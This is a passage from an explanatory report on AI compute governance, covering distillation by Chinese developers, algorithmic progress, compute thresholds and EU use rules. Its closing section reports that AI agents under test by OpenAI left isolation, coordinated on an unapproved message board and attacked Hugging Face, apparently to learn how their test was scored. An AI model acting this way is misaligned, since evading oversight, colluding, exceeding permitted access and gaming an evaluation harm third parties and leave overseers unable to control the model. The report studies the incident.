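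Anthropic did not sell access in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so the developers allegedly went through resellers. Anthropic looked for the campaigns in patterns of use because a single question from a distiller may look like any other user's. Very large numbers of similar requests from accounts that seem to act together are more suspicious.

Anthropic says it identified all three companies with high confidence, in some cases with help from other firms that had seen the same activity, but outsiders can't check its records. OpenAI and Google have also reported distillation by Chinese companies, and Toner thinks there is strong evidence that it happens. It is harder to establish how much each company gained.

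In September 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on R1, DeepSeek had replied to a similar accusation from OpenAI. It denied deliberately training its base model on OpenAI's outputs, but said that the web pages it had collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Some indirect distillation of this kind is hard to avoid because people post chatbots' answers online, but it would not explain thousands of fraudulent accounts.

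American officials then raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitments, according to a Reuters investigation published by Khaleej Times as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In September, the US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

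### What Reuters found in Chinese documents

For that investigation, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It concluded that distillation had gone from academic experiments to a common industrial practice. Companies had developed software to automate it and hired people to prepare the training material. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to developers who are short of chips because they pay for an expensive answer once and can reuse it in training many times.

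Several of the examples come from published research. In April 2025 Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then scoring and refining the material and training smaller Qwen models on it. In February 2026 researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Meituan, a food-delivery company, reported using GPT-4o to plan how several AI agents should divide up a programming job, and then training a smaller model on the plans.

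These papers are good evidence that the practice is widespread, but weaker evidence about how China's best models became so good. The researchers described their methods openly, which a company secretly distilling the newest version of Claude would be very unlikely to do. GPT-4o was also almost two years old by the time of the second paper.

In January 2026 eight Chinese agencies issued a policy on AI in manufacturing that supports distillation for industrial use, but Reuters found no instruction to distil American models. A factory that wants a small model to inspect car parts, for example, could distil a large Chinese one.

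### Do chip controls still matter?

Distillation weakens chip controls if it lets Chinese developers match American models with much less computing power. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap between Chinese and American models has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that better engineering, algorithms, data and model design also contributed.

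Toner's testimony is closer to the second view. She told the senators that public information doesn't show how much distillation contributes. She thinks it helps Chinese developers at least somewhat, but is unlikely to be the main reason they can follow American companies so quickly. She said Chinese researchers are "genuinely innovative" and that it would be a mistake to base policy on the assumption that they only steal.

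Anthropic argues that if Chinese models are good partly because they learned from American ones, their quality does not show that developers can do without chips. It also argues that extracting a model's abilities on a large scale takes advanced chips, so chip controls also limit distillation.

The first half of this is persuasive, and would apply to DeepSeek's models as well as Moonshot's if the accusations are true. The second half is only partly right. The teacher's answers come from chips that the American company owns or rents, so collecting them takes almost none of the distiller's own. Training on them does not take many either. Suppose one developer had all 16 million exchanges, with answers averaging 1,000 tokens, and used them to train a model with a trillion weights:

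6 × 10^12 × (1.6 × 10^10) ≈ 10^23 FLOP

That is a thousandth of a 10^26 run, and 29 H100s could do it in 100 days. A chip embargo would not prevent it.

Chips matter more before and after this step. The developer first needs a strong student model, which takes a large training run. Reinforcement learning afterwards can also take a lot of computing power, because the student has to produce many attempts at each task. Without enough chips for these stages, a developer could still end up with a weak model, however many answers it collected.

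The delay of Zhipu's GLM-5.5 is consistent with this, since the company seems to have relied on both rented chips and the answers of American models. Losing either would slow the company down, but it could partly compensate with the other.

### Penalties for copying

The main bill against distillation is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which Representative Bill Huizenga proposed in April 2026. It would have the government identify companies in China and Russia that improperly extract the abilities of American models. Officials would then consider putting them on the Entity List or imposing sanctions under a 1977 law on economic emergencies. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* reported in mid-April that the House Foreign Affairs Committee would take up the bill the following week. If it does not become law before the current Congress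 ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

The administration can act without the bill. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in July that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for covert distillation that amounted to theft. Reuters still described these as threats in mid-November. An Alibaba subsidiary was blacklisted later that month, but because of the Megaspeed affair, which was about chips, not distillation.

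The Entity List restricts exports to the companies on it, so it could cut a distiller off from American hardware and software. But if BIS's old advice on cloud services still holds, listing a company would not clearly prevent it from buying a model's answers. Sanctions under the 1977 law can also cover services. But that law exempts "informational materials", and according to the *Harvard Law Review* essay, a model's outputs arguably qualify.

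Another approach is to restrict access to a model based on who owns the customer, as BIS did for rented chips in November 2026. Distillation would probably escape the limit on rentals even if BIS counted a model's answers as indirect use of chips. Producing 16 billion tokens with a trillion-weight model takes about 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP. Over three months, that would occupy only about 40 H100s, even at a tenth of their peak speed, while the limit is 758.

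A rule for models would therefore have to count something else, such as accounts or answers, or ban Chinese-owned customers. Anthropic already had such a ban, and the three developers allegedly evaded it through resellers, one of which managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Stricter identity checks would make this harder but would also inconvenience ordinary customers, and Toner worries that they would make American companies less competitive. She prefers measures that also help against other kinds of misuse, such as sharing information about attacks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing such information by April 2026, without waiting for Congress.

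## Does algorithmic progress wear down a limit on compute?

Even developers who never copy another company's model need fewer chips each year to reach a given level of ability, because researchers keep finding better ways to train. A fixed limit on computing power therefore weakens over time, though nobody knows how quickly. *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year.

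### Effective compute

Researchers treat a better training method as if it were extra hardware:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

If a new method gets the same result with half the operations, a developer with 10,000 chips can do what used to take 20,000. This is usually called algorithmic progress, though most estimates of it also include gains from better training data.

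Suppose efficiency grows by a factor g each year. The compute needed for a fixed capability then falls by the same factor:

compute needed after t years = compute needed today ÷ g^t

For a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today, the requirement after three years would be:

at g = 3: 10^26 ÷ 27 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP

at g = 6: 10^26 ÷ 216 ≈ 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP

A developer would need about 1,070 H100s running for 100 days in the first case and 134 in the second, instead of 29,000. The American limit on foreign rentals allows about 758 H100s. Training such a model on that many chips would take more than ten years today, but less than five months after three years of progress at g = 3.

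### Four estimates

The first measurements came from image recognition. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* describes how Hernandez and Brown rebuilt 15 well-known models in 2020. They found that matching AlexNet, a breakthrough model from 2012, took 44 times less compute than AlexNet itself had used, which meant efficiency had doubled about every 16 months.

For language models, the standard reference is Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started from a known scaling law:

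error = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. The researchers then assumed that better methods make a model behave as though N and D were larger, by a factor that grows exponentially with time. They fitted this equation to 231 models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their result that the required compute halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The required compute therefore fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year, which most writers round to 3.

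In December 2025, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at a figure twice as high. Most tests of AI become too easy within a year or two, so they combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into one scale of capability. They then assumed:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k, 0.168, comes from comparing models of different sizes that Meta trained with the same recipe. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. Efficiency therefore rose by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

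The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025). Scher, who also worked on MIRI's draft treaty, used a simpler method. For each of about a dozen levels on a capability index, he found the models that had set a new low for the compute needed to reach it, and drew a line through them. The compute needed fell by a factor of 16 a year on the median line and by 57 on a weighted average, which he rounded to 60. After considering other research, he put his best guess at 20.

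| Estimate | Basis | Fall in compute needed per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Language models, 2012–2023, first stage of training only | 2.7 times | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Combined scores on 38 tests | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* | The author's judgement of the literature | 10 times | 2 to 50 |
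| Scher | Cheapest models at each level, 2023–2025 | 20 times | 2 to 200 |

### Why the estimates disagree

Part of the difference comes from what the researchers set out to measure. Scher measured how little compute a developer needs to repeat what another has already done. The second developer knows that the goal is possible and can train on the first model's outputs. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97 per cent of the original's abilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. That saving looks like better algorithms if you ignore the compute that went into the original model. Ho, Denain and colleagues left out models they knew to be distilled. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues covered only the first stage of training, before developers refine a model with human ratings or reinforcement learning.

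Better data also accounts for much of the progress. DeepSeek's V3 came out almost six years after OpenAI's GPT-2. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, V3 should be about a million times as efficient, but the two designs are not different enough to explain a gain that large. Developers have spent billions of dollars on cleaner and more specialised training data. Some of this data prepares models for the kinds of questions that appear in tests, so estimates of progress based on test scores may be too high.

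The statistics are weak as well. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated k from only 12 models. One of the three model families implied a yearly gain of 20 and the others implied 4 and 5, a difference they could not explain. Scher's lines for different levels range from a factor of 2 a year to a factor of 30,000. When he removed two models that a critic suspected of distorting the result, the average fell from 57 to 44, but the median stayed at 16. Epoch AI's review, whose author had worked on the 2024 estimate, also reports a criticism that the estimate assumed all developers had equally good methods at any given time, and that progress could therefore be up to nine times slower than it suggests.

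The people involved disagree less than you would expect from their headline figures. Scher predicted that the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model would fall by a factor of 20 in a year. The critic, who called his method unreliable, predicted a factor of about 13.

The rate of algorithmic progress also varies by skill. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the best test scores available for a given amount of training compute. Estimates based on older models still described newer ones well on four of six tests, but mathematical reasoning scores kept rising for the same amount of compute. None of these studies gives a separate rate for designing a pathogen or breaking into a computer network, the rates a regulator would most like to know.

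A factor of 3 to 6 a year seems a reasonable estimate for algorithmic progress at the frontier, and 10 to 20 a year for repeating what another developer has done. Both ranges could easily be wrong.

### Better methods help the leader too

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of greater efficiency. The "access effect" is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more people can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The "performance effect" is that the same budget produces a better model. Both effects apply to everyone, so a developer with more compute can use the same new methods to build an even better model.

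The effect is easiest to see with two developers that have the same algorithms and can each afford a run of 10^26 FLOP today. Export controls hold one developer's compute flat. The other's grows fivefold a year, which is the rate that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives for the most compute-intensive models. If efficiency triples each year, their largest runs are:

| Years from now | Restricted developer, physical FLOP | Restricted developer, effective FLOP | Unrestricted developer, physical FLOP | Unrestricted developer, effective FLOP |
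|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^27 |
| 2 | 10^26 | 9 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 2.3 × 10^28 |
| 3 | 10^26 | 2.7 × 10^27 | 1.3 × 10^28 | 3.4 × 10^29 |

The restricted developer's models improve every year, but after three years the developer has 1/125 as much effective compute as its competitor. The ratio doesn't depend on g, because g multiplies both developers' effective compute.

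The delay in years does depend on g. After T years, the restricted developer can match a model that the leader trained L years earlier if algorithms have since offset the leader's extra compute:

5^(T − L) = g^L

L = T × ln 5 ÷ (ln 5 + ln g)

After three years, the follower's lag is 21 months at g = 3, 17 months at g = 6 and 13 months at g = 20. Faster algorithmic progress shortens the lag even though the ratio of compute is the same in all three cases. The lag also depends on how fast the leader's compute grows. If it only doubled each year, the lag at g = 3 would be 14 months.

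Pilz and colleagues expect large developers to do better than this simple model suggests, because they can also keep some of their methods secret. A large developer's advantage shrinks when performance on a task has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, so more compute barely improves the leader's results while everyone else catches up.

Some evidence suggests that compute matters most at the frontier. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analyses 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and attributes 80 to 90 per cent of the best models' performance to training compute. Methods shared across the industry made training 7.5 times as efficient between the first and last parts of that period, or roughly 3.5 times a year.

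The result was very different at a modest level of performance. The compute needed to score 15 per cent on a difficult knowledge test, after adjusting for guessing, fell by a factor of 50 among major developers. With small developers included, it fell by a factor of almost 8,000. Pilz and colleagues predicted this pattern, in which old abilities spread quickly while new ones still depend on compute.

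The sample's figure for growth in compute at the frontier, almost 5,000-fold, is probably too high, though. The best early model in the sample was Meta's Llama 2 70B, even though OpenAI had already released the stronger GPT-4, and starting from a weaker model inflates the growth.

### Improvements that need a large computer

The calculations so far assume that a new method helps everyone by the same factor. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that some of the most important improvements help more in larger training runs.

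They compared a modern Transformer with an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text one token at a time. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If two developers had both switched from LSTMs to Transformers, the one with 30 times as much compute would therefore have had about 120 times as much effective compute as the other.

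Extending their results to 10^23 FLOP gives a total gain of more than 20,000-fold. Most of it comes from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers and a better balance between the number of weights and the amount of training text. The other changes they studied contributed little.

This makes compute limits look more durable. Developers' compute budgets grew about fourfold a year while researchers were measuring algorithmic progress, so some of the measured progress may have come from using a few good ideas in ever larger runs. A developer with a fixed number of chips would not get that part of the gain.

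The evidence for this is thin. Gundlach's experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, so the figure for 10^23 assumes that the pattern continues over a 100,000-fold increase in compute. Scale also can't explain why small models have improved so much. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for example, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on a broad knowledge test. Epoch AI suspects that both scale and better data are important, but hasn't been able to reconcile the numbers.

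### Research needs chips as well

Researchers have to test their ideas, and small tests can mislead them. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, said that many improvements "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Other ideas only work at large scale. Training a model to reason step by step would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2, but it works well with much larger models.

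A commenter on the online forum post *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that most recent algorithmic improvements would never have happened if computing power had stayed expensive, because they came from trial and error that the published papers leave out. If so, a limit on chips also slows algorithmic progress. However, the commenter offers no measurements, and a restricted developer can still read about methods that others have tested on their own chips.

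In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart point out that algorithmic research is intellectual work that AI may automate relatively early, which could make compute requirements fall much faster. But automated researchers would still need chips, both to run on and for their experiments. Epoch AI's author thinks the shortage of compute would probably prevent a runaway acceleration, but he puts the chance of a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency within a year at about 15 per cent if AI research becomes automated.

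Automating research would make chips more valuable to a restricted country, because it would use them to replace research staff as well as to run experiments. If a regulator is trying to keep one capability rare, automation could also make the required compute fall much faster than the regulator had planned for.

### Spending compute on the answer instead

A developer can also make up for a smaller training run by letting the finished model work longer on each question, either by writing out a longer chain of reasoning or by trying many times and keeping the best attempt. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that a capability that would normally take 10^26 FLOP of training might then need only 10^24. That would reduce the 29,000 H100s to 290.

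*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites a rough exchange rate. To cut inference compute by a factor of 10, a developer has to use between 10 and 100 times as much training compute. Going the other way, a hundredfold cut in training would make each answer 10 to 100 times as expensive. For a model with a trillion weights and an answer of 1,000 tokens:

normal answer = 2 × 10^12 × 1,000 = 2 × 10^15 FLOP

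longer reasoning = 2 × 10^16 to 2 × 10^17 FLOP

At 40 per cent of an H100's peak speed, the normal answer takes 5 seconds of chip time and the longer one takes 50 to 500 seconds. A criminal who wants to find one flaw in a bank's software can easily get that much chip time. Scher cites a study in which successful cyberattacks cost about $24 each in model use. But a company that needs 10,000 chips to serve its customers would need 100,000 to a million to give them all the longer answers.

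Inference scaling therefore undermines a limit on training runs much more than a limit on chips. A rival that wants to use AI throughout its economy still needs hardware to generate all those answers. Extra inference is also a limited substitute for training, because more attempts help most when the user can recognise a correct answer, for example by running a program.

Some apparent progress in training may also come from shifting compute from training to running the model. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B beat its Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute. Scher uses the pair to check his estimate, but he notes that the newer model is more expensive to run because it writes many more tokens per answer.

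### Spreading a run over many sites

Large clusters are easy to detect, but developers may not always need one. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps, which avoids the constant exchange of results between chips. The sites then send each other compressed summaries of how their weights have changed, merge the changes and continue training.

*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes one of the largest models trained in this way over ordinary internet connections. The model has 72 billion weights, and anyone could contribute chips and join or leave during training. Its developers say it performs about as well as conventionally trained models of similar size. According to 0G Labs (2026), a competitor, 70 contributors took part.

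0G Labs says it had trained a larger model, with 107 billion weights, eight months earlier. In its press release, the company cites published research on the training method and promises to train the model again in public and release the result. But the size of the run is hard to judge from the number of weights without knowing the number of training tokens.

These projects are still far behind the largest companies. BTC-ECHO's *Anthropic-Gründer horcht auf*, a German news report on research by Epoch AI, says that decentralised runs use about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models. Their compute has been growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models, so the gap shrinks by a factor of 4 each year. At that pace it would take about five years to close:

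ln 1,000 ÷ ln 4 ≈ 5

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* concludes that a frontier-sized training run over the internet is technically feasible, but that such projects probably won't gather enough chips for one this decade. Fast growth is easier from a small base, and eventually volunteers would have to supply tens of thousands of expensive chips.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that large companies already combine several of their own data centres to train some frontier models. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a company could run a 10-gigawatt training job across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. But each site would draw about 800 megawatts, so inspectors would easily find them.

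The harder case for inspectors is a developer with 29 hidden sites of 1,000 H100s each, small enough to run on ordinary cooling units. If the sites could work together without losing much speed, they could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. After three years of algorithmic progress at g = 3, a single site would be almost enough to train an equally capable model in the same time. A run that relied on volunteers would also have no single operator officials could order to stop, though they could still try to trace the chips.

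### What this means for a rival

Chip controls can keep a rival behind despite algorithmic progress. As long as the leader's compute keeps growing much faster than the rival's, the leader will usually reach new capabilities first. Its lead should be larger still because some methods work better at larger scale and experiments take compute.

The lead may be short, though. In the simple model, three years of completely flat compute produces a lag of one to two years. China's lag should be shorter, because its developers have added compute by buying, smuggling, renting and manufacturing chips. It would shrink further if a shortage of money or electricity slowed American companies' expansion.

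How much a year's lead matters depends on what the two sides are competing for. Pilz and colleagues point out that in direct contests, such as financial trading, even a slightly better model can win most of the rewards. A lead is less useful if the rival only needs to reach a fixed level. For example, the controls will delay an intelligence agency that wants a model capable of breaking into power stations, but they won't stop it from eventually getting one.

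### Keeping a capability from everyone

A fixed compute limit cannot keep a particular capability out of everyone's hands permanently if algorithms keep improving. The time it buys depends heavily on g. Starting from 29,000 H100s, a run of 100 days would come within reach of smaller clusters after:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Until 758 H100s are enough | Until 16 H100s are enough |
|---|---|---|
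| 3 times | 3.3 years | 6.8 years |
| 6 times | 2.0 years | 4.2 years |
| 20 times | 1.2 years | 2.5 years |

The first column corresponds to the American limit on foreign rentals and the second to the largest unmonitored cluster under MIRI's draft treaty. Better chips would shorten all these times, but algorithmic progress might slow down before it reached the smaller clusters, especially if the best methods need large runs.

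The right value of g depends on whether anyone has already built the model. If a company has trained it and sells access, others can distil it, so the faster catch-up rates apply. If every country obeyed a cap, there would be no stronger model to learn from, and the slower rates would be a better guide. A cap that starts before the dangerous model exists should therefore stay effective longer than one that starts afterwards. But officials setting the earlier cap would have to choose its level without knowing how much compute the dangerous capability requires.

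According to *The Closing Window*, as algorithms become more efficient, regulators would first have to lower the threshold for monitored clusters, which would bring more ordinary projects under the rules. Later, developers could train dangerous models on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. If one consumer graphics card were enough, controlling compute would probably no longer be feasible. The draft treaty would therefore restrict research as well, although such restrictions are difficult to enforce.

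Pilz and colleagues suggest using the delay to prepare. The largest developers will probably discover a dangerous capability first, and if they test for it and warn the government, others have time to build defences. A company could use its best model to find and repair software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. This works less well in biology, where designing a pathogen may be much easier than protecting a population against it. The plan also depends on the company keeping the model's weights secret, because anyone who obtains published or stolen weights can use the model without waiting for better algorithms.

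## How do controls on inputs compare with rules on development and on use?

Governments regulate most industries without rationing their inputs. They let companies make a product, then restrict harmful uses, ban the sale of versions that fail a standard, or hold the manufacturer liable for damage. Sastry and colleagues expect AI to need such rules too, but they argue that rules on finished models will not prevent the most serious harms unless governments also regulate development.

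They argue in part that regulators can't find every copy of a stolen or published model, because running one takes few chips. Criminals and hostile states also have little reason to fear the penalties.

They also argue that a small, ordinary-looking use can do enormous damage. A regulator watching the most popular services, or those connected to power stations, would still miss one person who designed a new pathogen on a rented server and posted the design online. Some harms could come from a model that a company uses only internally, where the model may have access to private code and its own weights.

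This is an argument for rules on development, which need not involve controlling chips. Sastry and colleagues connect such rules to chips by adding that a regulator has to detect development somehow, and that compute is the easiest input to track. A government could agree that it has to detect development and still rely on reports from the few companies that train the largest models, since it already knows who most of them are.

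### The case for regulating use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are among the best-known critics of controlling AI at the source. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they recommend that the main response to catastrophic risks be resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and adapt to it. They think drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse.

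Whether something is harmful often depends on facts outside the model and the chip. A persuasive email about a bank account can have the same text whether it is marketing or an attempt to steal passwords. Similarly, the same cluster could train a fraudster's model or one that detects fraud.

Their follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), describes three features that make a policy extraordinary and so in need of stronger justification: the policy acts on harm that has not happened yet, burdens people not directly responsible for that harm, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The American order against Anthropic's Fable model had all three. Narayanan and Kapoor consider chip export controls modest by comparison, but think they do little to keep dangerous abilities from spreading, because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed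 ones.

They would put the effort into defence instead. A terrorist with a recipe from a chatbot still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. Their example from computer security is fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail. Anyone can download fuzzers, and they have long found flaws on a scale no person could match, yet they became core tools for defenders.

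The comparison with fuzzers is only partly reassuring, because a fuzzer finds places where a program fails, but a person usually has to work out how to turn the failure into a break-in. AI agents can increasingly do both. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that many schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, and that the US government is bad at the patient, coordinated work that resilience requires.

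In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner agrees that dangerous abilities soon spread to ordinary computers. But she objects that calling controls draconian and futile, as many supporters of open models do, does not reduce the danger. She calls the delay before these abilities spread an "adaptation buffer" and, like Pilz and colleagues, wants governments to use it to prepare defences.

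Sastry and colleagues are closer to Narayanan and Kapoor than they first appear, because they would reserve compute controls for harms too large for anyone to pay for afterwards and leave the rest to fines, taxes and liability. The two sides disagree mainly about how many harms are that large and whether defences can be ready in time.

### Who has to follow the development rules?

A development rule needs a way to identify the models it should cover, and the main ones in force use training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, or about 100 days of computing on 2,900 H100s. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and a year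 later the Commission gained the power to fine developers who break them.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. They must publish a report on each new model they release and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

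New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final version identifies large developers by revenue of more than $500 million, rather than by their spending on training compute, as an earlier version did. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

| Trigger | Purpose | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
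| 10^25 FLOP (EU) | Covers the most capable general models | DeepSeek's R1, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and small biological models |
| 10^26 FLOP (California) | Leaves all but the largest training runs alone | The same models, and any capable model between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP |
| $500 million in revenue (California and New York) | Spares start-ups and universities the heaviest duties | A laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells little |

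One advantage of revenue over compute as a trigger is that it does not shrink when algorithms improve. The EU has a different safeguard. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* notes that regulators there can also classify a model by other evidence, such as benchmark scores, so staying below 10^25 FLOP does not guarantee an exemption.

President Biden's executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of its general one, to cover small biological models. AlphaFold 2 took less compute than that to train, so even the lower threshold would not have covered it.

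### Is compute a good guide to danger?

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, then head of the research arm of the AI developer Cohere, calls such thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She objects that no government has explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 over another number, and that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Known harms, such as toxic text and leaks of private training data, already occur in models far below either threshold.

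She also shows that small models often beat much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion weights, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. But the number of weights is only part of the calculation. Meta trained the smaller model on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion:

Llama 3 8B: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 7 × 10^23 FLOP

Falcon 180B: 6 × (1.8 × 10^11) × (3.5 × 10^12) ≈ 4 × 10^24 FLOP

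Llama had less than a twentieth as many weights as Falcon but used almost a fifth as much compute. The example still supports Hooker, though less strongly than the difference in weights suggests. Both models were also below 10^25 FLOP, so the comparison provides little evidence about the models the thresholds are meant to catch. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* points out that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute.

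In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) agree with Hooker that compute is a crude measure of risk, but think it works well as a first filter. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and a cloud company can check it without seeing the developer's secrets. Tests of a model's abilities are a better guide to risk, but nobody can run them until the model exists. Heim and Koessler therefore argue that regulators should use the threshold to choose which models to examine, then use test results to decide what the developer must do next.

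That addresses Hooker's complaint about harmless models, since a filter can let some through to the testing stage without much harm. It helps less with dangerous models that never reach the threshold. Ansari describes four ways to stay below it: fine-tuning an existing model, reusing parts of one, expanding a smaller one, or using more compute on each answer. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

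Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to count only the compute used in the main training run, partly because later refinement usually used so little. They acknowledged that refinement could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Developers now put far more compute into reinforcement learning than they did in 2024, so that advice is less sound now. The EU and California both count later training too.

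Neither counts the compute a customer uses to run the model. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) explains that this would be hard to fix because the threshold would depend on how each customer used the model, so the same model could be above it for one customer and below it for another.

Fixed thresholds also cover more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028, 165 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP and 81 will have passed 10^26. Hooker instead proposes a threshold that moves automatically to cover a fixed share of each year's models, and a risk index that combines compute with other measures. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer based partly on her essay, also suggests thresholds that move.

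This would make the number of models easier to manage, but a model could escape scrutiny because others had overtaken it, even though it was as dangerous as before. Heim and Koessler see reason to lower a threshold if algorithms improve, and to raise it if evidence shows that the models it covers are harmless or if the burden on small developers grows.

### What the EU forbids people to do with AI

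Rules on use don't need such a threshold, because they apply to a purpose regardless of which model is used. Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned several uses. For example, nobody may use AI to predict that a person will commit a crime based solely on a personality profile, or to build a face-recognition database by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet. From 2 December 2026 the bans extend to AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. Companies that break the original bans face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

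The Act allows some other uses but calls them "high-risk". They include sorting job applications, marking exams, deciding who gets a loan, and running critical infrastructure. The company that supplies such a system must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, keep records and make human supervision possible. The employer or bank that uses it must assign competent people to supervise it. A bank takes on these duties if it uses a language model to help decide on loans, but not if it uses the same model to write advertisements.

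Most of the high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The National Law Review gives the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Because of the delay, there is no record yet of how well these duties work.

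The lists make the rules precise, but lawmakers can only list uses they have thought of. Neither list mentions breaking into computers or designing pathogens, which governments leave mainly to criminal law. Rules on use also overlap with rules on development, since the supplier of a hiring system has to do much of the required work before anyone uses it.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a widely used website for sharing AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. The research group METR investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had been running about 1,200 agents in a test of hacking ability and meant to keep them isolated. But they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and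 files on a message board OpenAI had not approved, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, and OpenAI found on the 20th that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Because the damage happened during an evaluation, a rule that applied only from the model's release would have come too late to prevent it.

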